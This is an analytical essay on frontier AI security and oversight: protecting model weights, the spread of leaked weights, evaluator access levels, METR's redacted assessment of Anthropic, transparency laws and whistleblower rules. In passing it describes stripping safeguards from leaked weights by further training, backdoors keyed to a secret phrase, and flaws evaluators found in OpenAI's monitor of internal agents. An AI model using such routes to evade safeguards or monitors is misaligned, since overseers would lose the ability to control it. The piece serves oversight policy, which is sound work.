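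Competition makes the developer's choice harder, because isolated networks slow research and put off engineers used to working openly, and a rival that skips them may get to market first. AI Frontiers adds that some security work, such as fixing flaws in software that the whole industry uses, benefits competitors as much as the company that pays for it. Each company therefore has a reason to wait for another to do it. A serious breach might change everyone's mind, but secure buildings and supply chains take years to put in place, and the weights would be stolen before they were ready.

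Distillation also gives companies a financial reason to underprotect their models, because the people copying them are paying customers. Anthropic said its defences had cost it meaningful revenue, on trillions of tokens of traffic, and that the industry's incentives often favour doing nothing. If only one company turns distillers away, they can move to a less protected competitor.

The main reply is that developers already have strong commercial reasons to guard what they own. AI Frontiers put the cost of a leading training run at close to $1 billion in 2025, and a company loses control of its product once someone else has the weights. Google had guards, access lists and transfer logs before Ding's theft. Anthropic gave up revenue to stop distillation, though no law required it to. Developers also know their systems better than regulators do, and might spend their security budgets more sensibly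 if left to decide for themselves.

The reply is persuasive for a secret training method, where most of the loss from a theft falls on the developer. It is much weaker for a retired model that can still help someone attack a hospital's computers. Once customers have moved to its successor, the old model earns almost nothing, so the company has little commercial reason to keep paying for strong protection, even though a thief could do as much damage with it as before. The company also has little commercial reason to protect hazardous test questions and working jailbreaks, which were never products but could still do damage if stolen.

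Commercial incentives also don't guarantee enough protection against the strongest attackers. Rosen and Covino write that most frontier companies' security leaves them vulnerable to highly capable states and criminals. Their short memo doesn't give the evidence for this judgement, but the judgement is consistent with the modest security levels that developers have claimed.

### When weights become public

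Some leaks are much easier to repair than others, and a tier should take account of the difference.

| What leaked | What the developer can do | What it can't get back |
|---|---|---|
| Access key | Cancel the key | Anything people already did with it |
| Private test set | Write new questions | Fair comparison with older scores |
| Working jailbreak | Fix the model on its own servers | Copies of the model that other people run |
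| Training method | Look for a better one | Its lead over whoever read it |
| Weights | Ask websites to remove them and warn defenders | Control over the remaining copies |

Asking websites to remove weights makes the weights harder to find, which may put off casual users but won't stop anyone determined. If a developer got 99 per cent of 10,000 copies deleted, 100 would remain, and any one of them could be copied to replace those deleted.

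The developer also loses control of how the model behaves. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that people with the weights can remove a model's safeguards cheaply by training it further. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident while adapting the model for a harmless purpose, and standard tests often miss the change. The developer can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch to it. Licences are also hard to enforce. Chinese researchers allegedly used Meta's models for military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibited.

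A developer that quickly confirms a leak can still help defenders prepare by telling them what the model can do, so that they can fix the weaknesses it would be most likely to find. Officials can restrict the chips needed to run it on a large scale. A stolen model also loses its commercial edge as others catch up. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models trailed the best closed ones by about 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. But the danger doesn't fade at the same rate, because a model that can help someone make a pathogen remains just as helpful after better models appear.

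The LLaMA leak is a fair argument against treating every loss of weights as a disaster. No catastrophe followed, many researchers did useful work with the models, and in July 2023 Meta let almost anyone download the next version. Özcan and colleagues warn that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far is not evidence of safety. This goes slightly too far, because the absence is decent evidence about models as weak as the first LLaMA, though we can infer very little from it about models that can break into a well-defended company network.

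A developer that plans to publish weights can reduce the risk of a permanent mistake by first offering the model only on its own servers. Suppose that 5 models in 100 have a dangerous ability that the developer's tests miss, and that six months of hosted use would reveal it in 4 of them. Publishing all 100 immediately would irreversibly release five dangerous models. Waiting six months would reduce that to one, but would also delay 95 harmless models, or about 24 for each dangerous release prevented. The delay is worthwhile if the dangerous models could help cause a pandemic, but not if they are no more capable than models that anyone can already download.

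## Giving outside overseers access to protected material

When an AI developer claims that its model is safe, the evidence that would best test the claim is often in the developer's highest tiers. In the four-tier scheme, for example, the full safety case is Restricted, and someone who reads only the Open summary can't check the weakest step in the full argument. But if the developer sent the full version to everyone with a fair reason to ask, attackers and rivals would have many more places to steal it from.

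Developers usually compromise by letting a few outside evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions publicly. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends this approach by arguing that some of the company's safety information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. How much the public learns then depends on what the evaluators can examine and what the developer lets them publish.

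### What each kind of access can test

With *black-box* access, evaluators send a model prompts and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. *Grey-box* access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probability it gives to each possible next word. With *white-box* access, evaluators can examine all the internals and train the model further. To learn how the company works, evaluators need access to its records and staff, which none of these three provides.

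| Access | A claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Customers can't easily get weapons advice from the model | Whether the model has the knowledge but withholds it |
| Grey-box | The model is very unlikely to give a particular harmful answer | Whether an unusual prompt would change that |
| White-box | The model lacks a dangerous ability even after someone removes its safeguards | Whether a better method would bring the ability out |
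| Records and staff | AI is not yet greatly speeding up the company's research | Whether the records are complete |

The level of access affects how easily evaluators can find rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, evaluators with black-box access who try 10,000 conversations have only a 63 per cent chance of seeing it. They need about 30,000 for a 95 per cent chance. With grey-box access, they can read the probability of a particular short answer from a single query. Neither method would help much with a backdoor that responds only to a secret phrase. Evaluators with white-box access have a better chance of finding one, though they could still miss it.

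A developer can make black-box tests more informative by providing a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests. It can also allow some white-box tests without handing over the weights, by running evaluators' tools on its own servers and returning the results. Charnock and colleagues favour such arrangements but note that the more advanced privacy tools are still too slow or awkward for large models. For example, *secure enclaves*, which process data without exposing it to the people involved, require everyone to be online at the same time.

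### Two attempts at a common language

Charnock and colleagues published a taxonomy of access in January 2026, partly because the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice promises evaluators "appropriate" access without defining it. They separate access to the model, information about it and time to test it, and then propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
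|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

They believe these levels match three standards in the Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" processes. This is their own interpretation, and they expect the standards to change.

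Evaluators get anywhere from no time before release to more than 20 working days. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. SecureBio had about three working weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. A team that has five days and finds something odd on the fourth has little time to do more than report it.

The three levels are easier to use than the full taxonomy, but they combine things that the taxonomy usefully separates. An evaluator investigating how fast a company's research is moving needs comprehensive information but may never need to look inside a model, and none of the three levels describes that combination.

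Deeper access also creates more ways for things to go wrong. In May 2026 the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, published a way of mapping them. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and on consultations that together involved 39 experts, some of them from AI companies. Their Access–Risk Matrix sets six types of access, from simple queries to training data and computing infrastructure, against seven categories of risk:

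- **Model theft**
- **Capability reconstruction**, or rebuilding what a model can do without stealing it
- **Model manipulation**
- **Jailbreaks** and other ways round safeguards
- **Accidental exposure**
- **Credential compromise**, such as a stolen password or key
- **Access persistence**, when access outlasts the work it was for

Hurel and colleagues give each of the 42 combinations an indicative severity rating, which helps a company choose safeguards to fit the access it grants. They also say whether the developer, the evaluator or both should be responsible for each safeguard.

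The severity ratings are expert judgements, and Hurel and colleagues say their lists of risks and controls are incomplete. Google supported the project. The paper doesn't necessarily represent Google's views, but the company has a stake in how much access outsiders come to expect, so it would be good to test the ratings against real incidents.

METR (2026) disclosed two incidents that fit the matrix's categories of credential compromise and accidental exposure. In March, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models and ran up substantial charges. In May, attackers tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses and spent more on security.

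The matrix covers private evaluators of closed models. It leaves out regulators and law enforcement, so readers can't use it to decide how much a company should show a government.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. The team's six members work on company premises with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has no veto over the risk analyses they publish.

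OpenAI announced its own arrangement a month later, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets in | METR, with SecureBio and Accenture on narrower terms | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | For METR, nearly what the company's own risk team sees | Whatever the agreed scope of each project covers |
| Power over reports | Can require redactions but can't veto METR's | Can redact confidential information and ask for delays, but the assessors publish independently |

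Giving up the veto is an improvement, because readers of a review published under a veto can't tell whether the company suppressed others. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under terms agreed before the announcement. Those terms allowed Anthropic to stop publication or cut any part of the review, though it cut nothing.

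Access like this can uncover problems that nobody could find by querying a model. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found vulnerabilities in the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected production systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

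All of this remains voluntary, so a company can avoid evaluators it finds inconvenient. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic declined in September to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing.

METR works in both companies, so its staff could also unintentionally carry know-how from one to the other. To limit this, METR uses six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. This protects developers from one another, but it may also prevent METR colleagues who know a rival's systems well from checking the work.

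### METR's redacted assessment

The best test of these arrangements so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks. They held around fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw forecasts for a future model, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

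METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. On those figures, Anthropic would be improving its models at only about 1.2 times the old rate without help from AI, so the guess matters to anyone worried about AI systems improving themselves.

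Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the redactions. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions and to say whether they depended on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

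Readers can therefore check some parts of the assessment much better than others:

| Part of the assessment | What readers can do |
|---|---|
| Benchmark trend, 1.9 times the earlier rate | See the estimate, its 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and how other methods of analysis move it between 1.1 and 2.9 |
| Comparison with other developers | Compare it with the lower figure of 1.4, which METR got by including every developer's models |
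| Scores of unreleased models | See them, but not rerun the tests |
| AI's share of the acceleration | Read METR's guess without much of the evidence behind it |
| Bottlenecks that might slow progress | Take METR's word |

The unreleased models mattered because, as Mowshowitz points out, someone looking only at public models could argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. Even after the redactions, the public therefore learned something from inside access that it couldn't have worked out alone.

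Anthropic's reason is plausible. If rivals knew which bottlenecks its researchers had overcome, they would know where to focus their own research, and if they then sped up, the public would face more of the risk that METR was measuring. The redactions also protect Anthropic's revenue, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a particular redaction. It also seems unlikely that every redaction had to remove so much. On 4 December Jared Kaplan published a rough upper limit on the computing used to train most of that year's Claude models, although Anthropic had named computing as a sensitive subject in October. Anthropic might have been able to publish a rough figure for algorithmic progress too.

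The company controlled the scope as well as the text. Partway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. A company that can cancel a line of inquiry can withhold information without redacting anything. METR disclosed the cancellation, so readers at least know to ask about it.

METR also worked from a private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. In the public version, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research by a large factor, but less than two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two, considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, and said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied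 a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with the central estimate but left out how close it was to two, and only someone with both versions could have noticed the omission.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected of future models. The review may have influenced that decision, though the company was reconsidering its position anyway.

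METR's independence matters more when readers have to trust it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from the companies, though the companies give it free use of their models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. METR also admitted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Funding from donations can't remove that pressure, because an evaluator needs access to do its work.

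Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes a more basic objection to relying on evaluators, arguing that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgements. Research on loss of control of AI is young, with no settled way to measure whether a system might try to undermine human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. An accountant who approves a company's books applies rules that other accountants know, but METR had no such rules for its assessment. Cotra, who works at METR, was giving her own views and published the essay six weeks before the assessment. Her argument is a strong reason to publish anything that would help other researchers improve the methods, but a weaker reason to publish the settings of a particular training run.

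### What companies may legally withhold

Laws on AI transparency mostly cover documents that a developer writes about itself.

| Rule | What the public version may omit | Which officials see more | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Trade secrets, and details that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security | The state's emergency office receives confidential summaries of risks from internal use | In force since January 2026 |
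| New York's RAISE Act | Broadly the same | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Due to take effect in January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | Details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information | The European Commission's AI Office receives the full report | Voluntary, but the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act behind it since August 2026 |

SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a report. A developer that redacts either must describe and justify each redaction, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the unredacted information for five years. The developer decides what to redact without needing an official's prior approval. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation.

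The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature first passed would have let state officials see a developer's safety protocol with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding that lawmakers would bring it closer to California's law, which they did in 2026. The original rule was better for oversight because it distinguished between what the government could see and what the public could see.

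The EU Code has companies share more with regulators than with the public. Signatories, which include Anthropic and OpenAI, promise to give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security law requires redactions. They publish summaries only when needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. European officials must protect any trade secrets they receive, and the Commission can demand further documents or evaluate a model itself.

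None of these rules determined what METR could publish in November. SB 53 requires developers to justify redactions only in the documents they must publish, which don't include an independent evaluator's report. METR could disclose and describe the cuts because it had negotiated the right to do so. An evaluator with less bargaining power might get a contract that forbids such disclosure.

### Whistleblowers

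An employee who thinks a redaction hides something dangerous can sometimes report the danger despite the redaction. SB 53 bars developers from punishing staff who work on critical safety risks for reporting a violation of the Act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. These staff can report to the attorney general, federal authorities, or someone inside the company who has authority over them or can investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

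These protections are narrow. An engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety risks may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers violations of law. A METR evaluator with a desk at Anthropic is not Anthropic's employee, so SB 53 probably doesn't protect her. SB 53 also doesn't include journalists, foreign parliaments or outside researchers among its permitted recipients, so it wouldn't protect an employee who consulted three outside researchers, as Leopold Aschenbrenner said he had done.

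A 2016 federal trade secrets law is broader in that it lets anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to an American official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. But improving models twice as fast as before is not illegal, so someone who only thought the public deserved to see METR's evidence would not qualify.

The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, though New York's labour law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors as well as employees and, in some circumstances, people who go public after official channels have failed.

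### Remedies for a disputed redaction

A developer and its critics can disagree in good faith about a redaction, so it helps to decide in advance who else may see the redacted text.

The easiest remedy is a public note of what the developer removed and why. Lucas Sato, of METR, listed three things missing from its 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5: details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said that none of them affected METR's conclusions or tone. Comparing that list with the November table shows that the later redactions matter much more. But an honest description can reveal the protected information, and METR found some of Anthropic's redactions hard to describe for that reason. A note should at least state how long the missing passage is, which kind of harm justifies the cut, and whether a conclusion depends on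 the passage.

Readers can learn from a note what was cut, but not whether the cut was fair. A neutral reviewer could read both versions and judge. METR has done this for Anthropic's own reports. In its first review, METR (2025) found the redactions justified on balance. In a later one, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with the public reasons for them. In November, however, the work Anthropic had cut was METR's own, so someone else would have had to judge the cuts.

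Adding a second reviewer gives one more vetted person access and probably adds some weeks' delay. The best objection is that this reviewer sees only what the developer cut from a document, not what it never included. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covered Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, had no specific redactions to assess. Anthropic's report relied heavily on internal evidence that it only summarised, and METR did not review whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A developer that expected strict review of its redactions could write shorter reports. The reviewer therefore needs to ask what evidence the developer used, and needs the power to restore a passage or at least publish a disagreement.

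**Reading rooms** let more people see a document without giving them copies. Charnock and colleagues list on-site document rooms, escorts and staff screening among the safeguards that other industries use routinely. The company has to staff the room, and readers have to travel and leave their own software behind. Readers also have to work from memory, as AI companies did after reading the unpublished White House framework. A room works well for a 200-page safety case, which nobody could memorise, but poorly for a training method that fits in a paragraph. A more serious weakness is that readers can't run new analyses on the underlying data, which is often how people find mistakes.

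**Cleared evaluators** can run those analyses, but vetting them can take months, and they need better security. The added risk of a leak depends on how many people already have access. Suppose each reader has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking a file in a given year. If 500 employees can read it, the chance of at least one leak is about 39 per cent, and adding six evaluators raises it by less than half a percentage point. If only six employees can read it, adding six evaluators doubles the risk, from 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. Companies therefore have a weak case for refusing evaluators material that hundreds of staff can open.

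The best objection to clearance is that whoever grants it chooses the overseers. A company could favour people unlikely to embarrass it, and a government could exclude foreigners or critics. A small cleared group may also come to share the company's assumptions. Rotating the evaluators would help, but each rotation adds people who know the secrets. The Frontier Model Forum faces the same choice between a small group and an independent one in its trusted networks.

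The remaining remedy, **an unredacted copy for a public authority**, is now in dispute in Britain. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, wrote to Anthropic about METR's report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026) that Anthropic broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the full report or the missing information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

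Byrne (2026) replied the same day in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a copy in confidence by 11 December. He argued that a good reason not to publish something is not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. He is right on the principle. Anthropic said it was worried that other developers would speed up, but they would learn nothing from a copy that stayed confidential.

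The best objection is that the material might not stay confidential. MPs don't normally have security vetting, and a committee's offices are not built to withstand a foreign intelligence service. If Anthropic agreed to share the material with one committee, it would also find it hard to refuse other parliaments, and ten committees of eleven members would add 110 readers, plus their staff. A regulator such as the EU's AI Office is better placed because it has a legal duty of confidentiality, but it also needs secure systems and people who can understand the evidence.

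Legislators could compel a company to give access. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. This would work at least once, but companies might then stop inviting evaluators in, or stop writing down estimates that a legislature could demand, and outsiders would know less than before. A standing law that applied to every large developer would avoid punishing the one that had let outsiders in, but lawmakers would need to specify which records companies must keep.

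In the British case, the committee could ask the UK AI Security Institute to nominate two or three vetted specialists. The specialists could read the full report at Anthropic's premises and tell the MPs whether the missing evidence supports METR's conclusions. That would add very few readers, and the government would choose them rather than the company. The MPs would still rely on somebody else's judgement, but they would have a second opinion on evidence that perhaps only METR has seen outside Anthropic.
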